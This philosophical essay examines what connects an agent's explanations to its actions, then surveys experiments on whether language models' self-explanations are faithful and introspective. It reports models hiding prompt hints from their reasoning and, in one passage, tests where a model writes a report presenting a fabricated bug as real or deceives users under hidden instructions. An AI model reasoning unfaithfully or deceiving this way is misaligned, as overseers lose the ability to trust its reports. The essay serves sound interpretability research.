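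Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, gives the most explicit account of guidance in reasoning. He asks how inferring differs from merely having one thought after another. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The content of the first thought causes the second, but the depressive has not inferred it. The first thought's failure to support the second doesn't explain why, because people often infer things from premises that don't support them. Boghossian concludes that the depressive hasn't made an inference because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second. According to his Taking Condition, someone infers a conclusion from a premise only if she takes the premise to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

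The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible, not just unjustified. Nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. A person could think of the axioms and then of the theorem, but without a proof she couldn't see the axioms as supporting it. Boghossian also thinks the condition explains why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, but not for what happens to come into their heads.

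A natural objection is that most inferences are too quick for this. Someone who remembers that it rained all night concludes that there will be puddles, without noticing any thought in between about whether the one supports the other. Boghossian himself discusses a child playing hide and seek who sees his friend's bicycle and draws a conclusion from it. Boghossian replies that guidance can become tacit. People learn to use a phone by following rules, soon stop thinking about them, and try to recall them only when something goes wrong.

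It is harder to say what taking is. If it is one more belief, something has to connect that belief to the conclusion, which starts the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise. Boghossian acknowledges that he has not explained the taking state or dealt with this regress. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that a thinker implicitly takes a premise to support a conclusion when rules built into the architecture of her mind guide her from one to the other. This stops the regress, because a built-in rule is not a further premise. But Boghossian imagines a creature whose wiring leads it directly from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if we call that an inference, the creature does not seem to understand why the theorem is true.

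An explanation can also be linked to an action by more than accident without guiding it. In baseball, a knuckleball is a pitch with almost no spin, which makes it flutter unpredictably. Suppose a pitcher throws it well for ten years, then studies films of his throws and works out why the ball flutters. His explanation guided none of those throws, but it is no accident that it fits them, because he derived it from them.

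### Why a cause is not enough

Davidson found a more serious difficulty with guidance in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and having it caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go *for* that reason, or even intentionally.

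Philosophers call such a route from reason to action a deviant causal chain. It can also happen in arithmetic. Suppose a pupil knows she must carry a ten, and the thought of getting it wrong makes her so nervous that her hand jerks and leaves a short stroke above the tens column. She later reads the stroke as a 1 and gets 95. Her knowledge of carrying caused the stroke, and the stroke was what the sum needed, but she made it by accident rather than because ten ones make a ten.

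Davidson considered adding that the belief and the desire must first cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold. That doesn't help, because the new desire might unnerve him too. He still thought that reasons are causes, but gave up hope of defining the right way for them to cause an action. *On deviant causal chains* argues that we don't need a general criterion.

Philosophers have studied the same problem for beliefs in more detail, as part of the theory of the basing relation. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes several theories of what it takes for someone to base a belief on a reason. On one theory, the reason must cause the belief. On another, it must seem to her a good reason for the belief. A third requires her to be disposed to revise the belief or give it up if she loses the reason. On a fourth, basing depends on what she would say in defence of the belief. This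 last theory would have trouble with people who confabulate. If the split-brain patient P.S. came to believe that he had picked a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, it would matter that he gave this explanation only after he had picked it.

A person can also think a reason is good without believing for that reason. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, describes Martin, who believes that Mars has a lot of water under its surface and that the conditions for life are common throughout the universe. Martin judges that each of these is good evidence for life elsewhere. But he is exhausted after months of looking for a job, and he comes to believe in extraterrestrial life only because of the second, though the first still seems to him a good reason. Turri therefore thinks that a reason must cause the belief. He then has to exclude deviant causes, a problem that *The Epistemic Basing Relation*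 calls the most common objection to causal theories.

One answer is to require the cause to be direct, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. This excludes too much. Someone may infer "*p* and *q*" from "*p* and *q* and *r*", and then infer *p*. According to *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, her belief that *p* is based on the first belief, although she reached it through the second. A direct cause is also not enough. In one of Turri's examples, a fault in a man's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that a football team will win twelve games.

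Another answer is counterfactual dependence: the person would not have acted as she did if she had lacked the reason. But as Brewer points out, the climber's release of the rope does depend on his belief and desire, since he would have kept hold without them. Dependence can also be absent when the connection is good. Turri imagines a butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a scale. Suppose he believes that a slab weighs 25 pounds because the scale says so. The reading is his reason, but if the scale had been covered, he would have formed the same belief by eye.

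Marshall Swain allowed for such backups. On his view, a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it, provided that the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had not and the person had still held the belief. Turri objects with an imaginary baseball game. Curt Schilling pitches the Red Sox to a win while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't played, but he contributed nothing to this victory. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Kevin McCain instead relies on an interventionist account of causation, on which a cause is roughly something one could alter to alter the effect. McCain holds that this handles both backups and deviant chains. It isn't obvious how the account excludes the climber, since altering his belief would also have kept his grip tight.

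Requiring the details of a movement to depend on the details of the plan handles the climber's case better. If he had decided to let go, he could have planned to release his left hand first, or to wait until the other man was above a ledge, and his movements would have followed that plan. When he lets go because he loses his nerve, there is no plan for his movements to follow. Christopher Peacocke proposed a condition of this type in 1979, but saw that it was not enough. He imagined a scientist who reads a person's intentions from her brain and then produces exactly the movements she intended. The movements would match her plan in every detail, but the ability to turn plans into movements would be the scientist's rather than hers.

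This suggests that the agent should make the link by exercising its own ability. Ernest Sosa's standard example is an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if she shot skilfully, and *apt* if it hits the target because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, offers a single solution to the problem of deviant causes in action, perception and knowledge, and describes knowledge as belief that is correct through competence rather than luck.

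Turri applies the same idea to basing a belief on a reason. When a microwave oven heats a cup of water until it boils, the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water. If the oven instead sets fire to its own wiring and the fire boils the water, the oven has caused the boiling without exercising that power. Similarly, Turri holds that someone believes something for a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests her cognitive traits, her dispositions or habits of forming and keeping beliefs. On a corresponding account of action, the climber's release of the rope would manifest his nerves and not his ability to act on his reasons.

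Turri does not define manifestation. He argues that people sort the cases easily and that an explanation has to start from something. A more worrying question is which traits count. Boghossian's depressive has a habit of moving from thoughts about fun to thoughts about suffering. If the second thought is a belief, Turri's definition seems to make the first the depressive's reason for it, but Boghossian denies that the depressive has inferred anything. Turri could exclude the habit by counting only dispositions to respond to something as a reason, but that would bring back something very like taking. He could also accept the result, since he allows that people have bad habits of reasoning. That may be right for belief in general, but it is too generous for understanding, because a pupil could have a reliable habit of writing down a 1 whenever she thinks "ten ones make a ten" without seeing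 any connection between the thought and what she writes.

### Reading off the process

The philosopher David Armstrong compared introspection to a scanner in the brain that detects the brain's own states. On this view, a person's account of what she did is correct for much the same reason as the detective's record. The view also fits Ericsson and Simon's claim that people can usually report what they are attending to while solving a problem. P.S. lacked this connection, because the part of his brain that produced speech had no access to the process that made his left hand point to the shovel.

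But people can act or believe for reasons they cannot identify. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes customers in a bar who receive subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. Many of them come to believe it. If they respond to such messages reliably, we might say that they know the bar sells hot pretzels and that the messages are their reason for believing it, even though none of them could cite the messages.

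A system can also report perfectly how it made a prediction without any understanding of what it is predicting. Suppose someone adds a log to the program LOOK-UP, so that after each prediction it prints which row of the table it used. The log will always be right because it comes from the process itself, but nobody would say that adding it gave LOOK-UP a better understanding of falling objects. Reading a self-explanation off the process is the right connection if we want the explanation to be faithful, but it doesn't show whether an understanding agent would use that process.

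Even when we care only about faithfulness, the share of correct reports can mislead us. Suppose a pupil adds by carrying half the time (method A) and by rounding the other half (method B), in no order we can predict. Before she tells us which method she used, we have one bit of uncertainty about it, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. The information in her report is how much it reduces that uncertainty.

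If she says "A" after every sum, she is right 50% of the time. But she would have said "A" whichever method she had used, so her report carries no information about which one she used.

Now suppose that she is right 90% of the time under either method. When she says "A", the chance that she used A is 0.9. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

so her report has given us about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

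| Methods she uses | What she reports | Correct reports | Information about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | always "A" | 50% | 0 bits |
| A and B equally | the right method nine times in ten | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| A and B equally | always the method she did not use | 0% | 1 bit |
| only A | always "A" | 100% | 0 bits |

A pupil who always names the wrong method gives only false reports, but they vary with the method she used, so anyone who knows her habit can tell exactly what she did. The pupil who only ever carries and always says "A" gives true reports that don't depend on her method. If she started rounding, she would still say that she had carried.

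However, a pupil with an excellent memory for her own methods would also say "A" every time if she only ever carried. Her reports would also give no information, because there was no uncertainty about her method to remove. The two pupils differ in what each would say if she had rounded instead.

A figure such as 0.53 bits also doesn't show the direction of causation. A pupil might choose a method by saying its name to herself and then follow it nine times out of ten. The numbers would be the same, but her words would be guiding her sums, like the shopping list, rather than recording them.

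### One grasp behind both

One attractive answer is that the explanation and the action have a common source. If the same grasp of place value leads the pupil both to carry and to explain carrying, her explanation and her action will fit each other even if neither produced the other. She doesn't have to consult her explanation before she acts, so Ryle's regress doesn't arise.

In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) gives the fullest defence of this kind of view. He distinguishes practical understanding, which guides action, from theoretical understanding, which puts someone in a position to answer questions that call for an explanation. Philosophers who think that all understanding involves some relation to an explanation must deny that Phil Niekro, a famous pitcher, understood the knuckleball if he couldn't explain it. Expert batters raise a similar problem for this view. They succeed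 by repeatedly moving their eyes to where the ball will be next, and research suggests that they don't know they do this. But philosophers who think that understanding is always a practical ability must deny that a physicist who can't throw understands the knuckleball.

Bengson objects to the view that there are simply two kinds of understanding, as there are two minerals called jade. We know that the two minerals have nothing deeper in common, Bengson argues, but we don't know this about the two kinds of understanding. If the two kinds had no common nature, it would also be hard to explain how they could combine into something better than either, as they seem to do in a player who is also a coach.

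Bengson himself proposes that understanding a thing, in theory or in practice, is having a *noetic* conception of it. A conception is how someone thinks of a thing, and it is noetic if it is correct, includes the thing's central features, connects those features with one another, is consistent with the person's other relevant conceptions, and uses only concepts the person has mastered. Bitzer, a schoolboy in Dickens's *Hard Times*, defines a horse by reciting that it has four legs, eats grass and has forty teeth, twenty-four of them grinders. Even if his list is correct and complete, he doesn't connect eating grass with having so many grinding teeth, so he doesn't understand horses.

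A skilled woodworker's conception of a fretsaw contains a different type of connection, for example that several short pulls should follow a turn of the blade. This conception guides what she does, and because it connects the steps with one another and with what she knows about blades and wood, she can adjust when the wood is damp or the teeth are blunt. A conception that identifies causes or general principles lets someone explain why something happens. Bengson thinks that a player who also coaches has one conception that both guides action and provides explanations, and he calls this state "an integrated whole".

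Bengson finds a common source for explanation and action only in people who can do both, like the player-coach. Others who understand may have just one of these abilities. An immobile scholar may understand the theory of ballet but be unable to dance, while a dancer may know nothing of the theory. Bengson holds that the scholar and the dancer have understanding of the same general nature.

Bengson's definition requires a person's conceptions to be consistent with one another, but that doesn't rule out a coach who learnt to throw a knuckleball by feel, much later learnt the physics from a book, and never connected the two. Each of his conceptions is correct and well organised, and they don't conflict. Bengson could reply that this coach has two conceptions while the ideal coach has one, but then we need a way to count conceptions. The obvious test is whether a change in how the coach thinks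 about the grip would alter both his throws and his explanations. That test relies on the connection that the single conception was supposed to explain.

Perhaps the source need not be a single state. Jeuk (2017), in *Overcoming the Disunity of Understanding*, argues that bodily and conceptual understanding interact through a schematic structure. He criticises accounts such as Hubert Dreyfus's and Michael Wheeler's for separating the two so sharply that it is unclear how they could interact. If the two overlapped in this way, some matches between explanation and action would be non-accidental and others would be lucky. For example, the coach's throws and explanations might share a sense of how the fingers release the ball, but not an idea of how air flows over the seams.

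A common source can also produce an action deviantly. If the nervous pupil's grasp of place value makes her hand jerk and also enables her to explain carrying, that grasp is the source of both the stroke and the explanation. Whichever structure we prefer, we still need a condition like Sosa's or Turri's, that the agent was exercising an ability.

### Part of understanding, or a sign of it?

Even if philosophers agreed on the right connection, they could still disagree about whether it is part of what understanding is or only a usual effect of understanding, and therefore good evidence of it.

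The argument that the connection is constitutive starts from how we judge cases where only the connection is missing. Turri describes a juror who has listened carefully to a trial and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty, but ignores them and forms her belief in his guilt by tossing a coin. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but it isn't well founded, because she doesn't hold it for those reasons. Holding a belief for good reasons is what makes it well founded, not merely a *sign* that it is. Defenders of the constitutive view say the same about the connection between an agent's correct actions and its correct explanations. The machine with the teacher inside lacks only a connection between her and the chip, and adding it seems to turn two separate abilities into an understanding of addition.

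They can also point out that a sign of something stops mattering once we know about the thing itself. If a laboratory test has shown that a patient has an infection, whether she has a fever makes no difference to the diagnosis. But we already knew how each part of the machine worked, and it still seemed to matter whether the parts were connected.

The rival view is that understanding is a state that underlies what people do and say. Bengson takes it to be obvious that this state is "distinct from its exercises or effects", since a musician still understands her instrument when she is asleep. On this view, playing well and explaining well are effects of her understanding, and so is the fit between them. The teacher inside the machine, then, understood addition before anyone connected her to the chip. The connection created no new understanding and only let hers affect the sums.

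To decide between these views, we need a case in which someone has the state but lacks the connection. The ballet scholar probably isn't such a case. She can't dance, but she could tell a dancer to shift weight to the other foot, so her explanations do guide the actions open to her. A better test would be someone who explains ballet superbly, can move and wants to dance well, but never uses her explanations in anything she does, including teaching. If she would still understand ballet, the connection cannot be constitutive of understanding it.

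If she wouldn't, the connection is necessary for understanding, but it could still be an effect of it. Every person who understands anything has a heartbeat, but no one thinks a heartbeat is part of understanding. We would also have to ask whether we can describe the underlying state without mentioning what it enables people to do. Hills had to mention such abilities to describe what a reciter lacks. Bengson defines a noetic conception by its content, its organisation and mastery of its concepts, which seems to describe the state alone. But he also says practical understanding has to be "poised" to guide action, and theoretical understanding to answer questions.

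This suggests that the two sides may be talking about different things. A sleeping musician still understands her instrument, but she is not acting on anything she could explain, so *exercising* the connection between explanation and action can't be part of her understanding. She is still ready to use what she knows if she wakes and hears a wrong note. The constitutive view is much more plausible as a claim about this readiness, and the evidential view as a claim about what she does on a particular occasion. If she hears the wrong note and doesn't correct it, she may just be tired. If nothing she could explain would ever help her correct a note, it is much harder to say that she has the same understanding and has only lost one of its effects.

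## How can the connection between explanation and action be tested?

Hearing a musician play once and explain once can't tell us whether her explanations would ever help her correct a wrong note, because her playing and her explanation may match by accident. We have to change one thing and see what else changes. For example, a teacher could mislead a pupil about carrying the 1 and then check her sums.

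Researchers can experiment on a language model in many more ways than a teacher can on a pupil. They can add something to the question, train the model to behave differently, or change its internal values while it runs. Most of their experiments concern models' explanations of their own behaviour, so they mainly test whether those explanations are faithful, and only sometimes whether a model uses what it knows about a subject.

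### Planting a cue

In the simplest test, researchers put something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether a model that follows it mentions it in its explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 by showing models multiple-choice questions with their answers, in which the correct answer always came first. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models then followed this pattern. Their explanations gave other reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings.

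Later versions use a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers recorded a model's answer to a question, then asked the question again, starting with a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thought the answer was one of the other options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. They left out questions on which the model didn't switch, since the hint had not visibly changed anything.

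Suppose a model switches its answer on 300 questions out of 1,000 and mentions the professor in 90 of those cases (30%). Models choose their words partly at random, so some of the switches might have happened without the hint. If the model would have made the same switch on 30 questions when asked again without the hint, the hint caused only about 270, and the score should be nearer 33%. We would also want to know how often the model mentions the professor when it doesn't switch. If that rate is also 30%, a mention is not evidence that the hint affected the answer.

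In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models used the hints but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises another study, which found three reasoning models much more faithful than models without such reasoning, though it tried only one type of hint. These results show that a model can leave a cause of its answer out of its reasoning. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so the results don't show how often the models of late 2026 do this.

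*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that leaving out the hint is not always unfaithful. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C, find a good argument for it, and choose C because of that argument. Similarly, someone who takes up a chess opening after seeing a champion play it may mention only the opening's merits. If those merits convinced her, her explanation leaves out the champion's influence but still gives a real reason for her choice.

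When a model does mention the hint, we still don't know what links its words to its answer. If it answers first and then explains, a correct mention suggests that it is reporting what happened. But a chain of thought comes before the answer, so writing "the professor says C" may be part of what makes the model choose C. To find out, researchers have to change the words and check whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. According to *Lie to Me*, they concluded that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

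Okcu and colleagues used this method to clearly change gpt-oss-20b's next move in the maze by inserting a sentence. But they wrote the sentence themselves, so the experiment shows only that text can guide the model, not whether the text expresses anything the model has grasped about the maze.

### Asking what would change the answer

Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own behaviour. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative. The researchers ask it for a small change that would reverse its verdict, and it replaces "terrible" with "great". They then give it the edited review and see whether the verdict changes. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), call such edits self-generated counterfactual explanations. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the second verdict has to come from a new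 conversation, because the first verdict might otherwise influence it.

This test treats an explanation as a prediction that can turn out false. If the edited review still gets a negative verdict, the word "terrible" was not enough by itself to account for the first one. But a model can pass too easily by replacing the whole review with "I loved every minute", which changes the verdict without revealing why the model classified the original as negative. Asking for the smallest possible edit makes success more informative but harder, because the model has to predict roughly how small an edit would still change its verdict.

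*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits changed the models' own verdicts more often and were more likely to target the words that people would pick out as evidence. When the prompt used a rationale to guide the edit, the edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but they were less faithful as explanations because they changed the verdict less often.

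Even a correct prediction doesn't show that a model has examined its own process, because anyone who has read a few reviews would expect "great" to help. The model may be using the same knowledge of praise and criticism to reach its verdict and to make its prediction. That would be a good sign that it understands reviews, since the same knowledge would govern both its judgements and its explanations of them, but it would be weak evidence that the model knows anything about itself.

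### Teaching a model a preference

One way to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge is to give a model a preference that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options according to randomly generated weights for each attribute.

A model could learn from examples to choose flats by counting natural light three times as much as quiet, without being told these weights. Suppose flat A scores 8 for light and 2 for quiet, while flat B scores 5 and 9. The model picks A, because its total is 3 × 8 + 2 = 26 and B's is 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. Someone who gave light and quiet equal weight would pick B, by 14 to 10. If the model later reports that light matters about three times as much as quiet, it can't have worked this out from what people generally want in a flat.

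Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report their weights accurately. Training the models to give such reports made the reports more accurate, and this improvement extended to other complex decisions, including some the researchers had not trained the models to make. In a related 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking.

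Because the weights were random, a close match between weights and reports is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their choices as they made them. Training might have given a model both a habit of choosing bright flats and a separate belief that it likes bright flats, with nothing to keep the two consistent afterwards. Researchers could test for this by changing the habit with further training and then asking the model about its preferences again.

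### Could anyone else have known?

To control for general knowledge, a test can check whether an outside observer with the same evidence describes the model just as well. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour. If a model has similar access, it should describe itself better than another model can.

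Felix Binder and colleagues tested this connection in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of question, the first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did. The first model still predicted itself well after further training changed its behaviour, so it was not just repeating what it had learnt about its old behaviour.

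This seems to be a real link, but Singh and colleagues note that the model might be simulating its own answer. An English speaker who is asked which tense she would use can try out both in her head and report which sounds right. Her prediction is correct because she uses the same ability that she uses in conversation, even if she can't state the rule. Similarly, a model's success at predicting *what* it will do is little evidence that it could explain *why*.

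Other apparent successes have been discounted because an outsider did the task equally well. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, so a high temperature makes its sentences stranger. Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), asked models to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. They then gave the prompt and the sentence to other models and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the writer was no more accurate than the other models.

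The report in this experiment was still not accidental, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. But the link ran through words that anyone could read, as when a pupil checks her written working to find out whether she carried a digit. So an explanation that fails the outsider test may still be connected to the action. The failure shows only that the model had no way of reaching the answer that an outsider lacked.

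Even a simple classifier can serve as the outsider. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a prompt gave Llama-3-70B false evidence, for instance that the capital of France was Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's inner state favoured the answer it remembered, Paris, and sorted the results into three levels. The model predicted the right level 46% of the time, which they took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, but let it see only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50% of the time, so the names alone contained enough information to do as well as the model.

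*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Injecting a thought

Researchers can make sure that the evidence is inside the model and not in the prompt by inserting it themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the patterns that represent known concepts and added them to a model's internal activations while it worked. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on only some trials. The model then had to say whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

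*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when there was none. The low number of false alarms matters more than the low success rate. Injecting the concept of lightning may lead the model to produce the word "lightning" just by making that word more likely. It is harder to see why the injection would also make the model say it had detected an injected thought.

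Singh and colleagues proposed a simpler reason. The injection puts the model in an unusual state, and the model may detect only that something is odd. To check this, they added trials without an injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had shown roughly the same pattern as Claude in the original test, but they also reported injected thoughts in many of the new trials. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference, neither model could reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't show that the models have introspection, but they don't conclude that the models lack it.

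Other results suggest that models can detect an injection without having a clear view of it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found some evidence of introspection in models with public weights, even after several controls, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models could often detect an injection but then confabulated what it was about. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters detected injections with 75.2% accuracy when it had no background information, and with 37.9% accuracy after it had read a document about introspection in models. This drop raises doubts about what the model had been detecting.

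At best, these experiments show that a model can detect and report one of its internal states. They don't connect the report to anything the model does for a reason, because an injected thought about lightning plays no part in solving a problem.

### Moving the action by moving the explanation

To find out whether a model's description of itself guides its behaviour, one has to change the description and see whether the behaviour changes. In the experiments on models that reported their weights or described themselves as risk-seeking, the researchers instead changed the behaviour and saw that the descriptions followed. These results show that the descriptions track behaviour, but not that they guide it. Similarly, a smoker who cuts down from twenty cigarettes a day to ten will report the change if asked, but persuading him that he smokes only ten wouldn't necessarily make him smoke less.

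Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, came close to doing this with four fairly small models. The models played two games in which the player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon to win more, at the risk of losing. They also answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on risk-taking. The researchers then looked for patterns that, when added to a model's internal numbers, would change its choices or its descriptions of itself.

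Patterns that the researchers took from descriptions of risk-taking people changed what the models said about themselves. Across different patterns, models and questionnaires, the effect was clearly larger than that of random patterns in 31 of 40 comparisons. In the games, it was clearly larger in none of 40. Patterns taken from the models' own choices had a clear effect on the games in all 16 comparisons, but only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Patterns taken from instructions, such as an instruction to take as many risks as possible, seemed to affect both. But when the researchers removed components related to surface features, such as choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on the games remained.

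The experimenters also made reports and choices move in opposite directions by combining a pattern that raised risk-taking in the games with one that lowered it in the questionnaires, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. When both patterns raised or both lowered risk-taking, reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. In those cases, the model's answers would have looked like an honest description of its behaviour, although the experimenters had set the answers and the behaviour separately.

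These results are good evidence that a model's self-description can match its behaviour by accident, but they are less decisive about whether the self-description was wrong. A pattern taken from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so the models may not have had a general attitude to risk for the questionnaires to describe. People's willingness to take risks also varies considerably between areas of life. Questionnaires also cover general traits rather than the reasons for a particular choice, such as turning over the next card.

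### One pattern for saying and doing

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a closer connection in Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they looked for internal patterns that make a model ready to say a particular word. For each token, they calculated which pattern would make the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. They call the space of these patterns the J-space. About 25 of the patterns are active at a typical moment, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers.

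When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently thought of a sport and was about to name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active. The researchers swapped it for the pattern for "rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. They then made the same kind of swap with patterns the model was using to reason. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model first has to work out that the animal is a spider. The pattern for "spider" was active even though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

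In the most relevant experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and used different tasks to test how this one change affected several abilities.

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
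| Give the word for "hello" in it | *hola* | *bonjour* |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | yes | yes |

The model's report and its inferences changed together, as expected if they have a common source. Writing Spanish did not depend on this pattern, even though it was also active during that task.

A similar experiment concerned line length. The model could continue a passage with regular line breaks and break its own lines in about the right place. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46. The researchers then replaced every active number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but it kept breaking lines where it had before.

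Suppose the model had explained a line break by saying that the line was already 46 characters long, and that this length had in fact led it to break the line. The exchange would have made this explanation false without moving the break. The explanation and the break may still have a common source, because both depend on something that counts the characters. To find it, the researchers would have had to change the count earlier, before it reached the J-space. A failed exchange shows only that the connection does not run through the place where the researchers intervened.

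Their method also has gaps. It finds only concepts named by a single token, and it identifies which concepts are active but not how they relate, so it could not distinguish "the spider ate the ant" from "the ant ate the spider". Exchanges worked worst for small numbers. Either the model calculates with them outside the J-space, or the method misses where it represents them. It is therefore unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of carrying shares any pattern with the two pathways it used to add. Most of the reports in these experiments were also single words, such as the name of a language, which are much simpler than an explanation of why carrying works. Researchers could apply the same method to a longer explanation by exchanging "ten" for "one" and checking whether the sums changed along with the explanation.

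### Does a trained link count?

If a model's explanations and actions are unconnected, its developers may be able to connect them through training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of correct explanations of what information a feature carried, how internal states affected one another, and which words in a prompt had influenced an answer. The models could then explain new cases. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable.

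A model's explanations can reflect real self-knowledge even if researchers trained it to give them, just as pupils can know what they are doing even if teachers taught them to explain it. But the training may only have made the explanations match how the model currently solves problems, without connecting the two. Researchers could test this by changing how the trained model solves a problem. If its explanation changed correctly without further training in explaining, the original training would have built a connection.

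Even a reliable connection may be too simple to add much to a system's understanding. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of a model's internal numbers exceeds some limit. The message would be correct and have the right cause, but the rule would not represent the model's state *as* altered. A model could learn a similar rule in training, and it would add as little to the model's understanding as the log of table rows added to LOOK-UP's.

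Training can also work in the other direction, from what a model would say to what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks and trained it to respond to a request for reflection with a few paragraphs about the principles that applied. They did not train it to finish the tasks differently. They then tested it on other tasks without asking it to reflect.

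In one set of 27 tests, the model had to take over from an agent that had looked for bugs in a program, found none, and secretly created one. The model then had to write a progress report, which was scored from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. In another set of 100 tests, the model had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

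The researchers then suppressed the patterns for words related to ethics and reflection that had become more active after training. In the first set of tests, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, almost back to where it had started, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. The patterns that would have helped the trained model state its principles therefore also made its reports more honest. In the second set, suppression made both models more deceptive, and the untrained model scored 0.48 and the trained one 0.23. The difference between them fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on these patterns.

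This is closer to guidance than any of the reports of weights or temperatures, because the researchers changed what the model was disposed to say and its conduct changed too. Strictly, though, the training was a common source of both changes. The model wrote no reflections during the tests, so no written explanation came first to guide its actions. The training texts also discussed what honesty required in situations similar to the tests, and the model may have learned honest habits from them. A more demanding test would train the model to explain an unfamiliar principle, such as that a progress report should always begin with whatever went worst, and then check whether its reports began that way in kinds of work the training had never mentioned.

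## Can a system understand if its abilities are not integrated?

A model may add well and explain addition well even if tests find no connection between its explanations and its actions. One could argue that each ability shows some understanding of its own. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann give the fullest defence of a view like this. They call language models polyphonic because the many mechanisms behind each output sometimes combine and sometimes compete.

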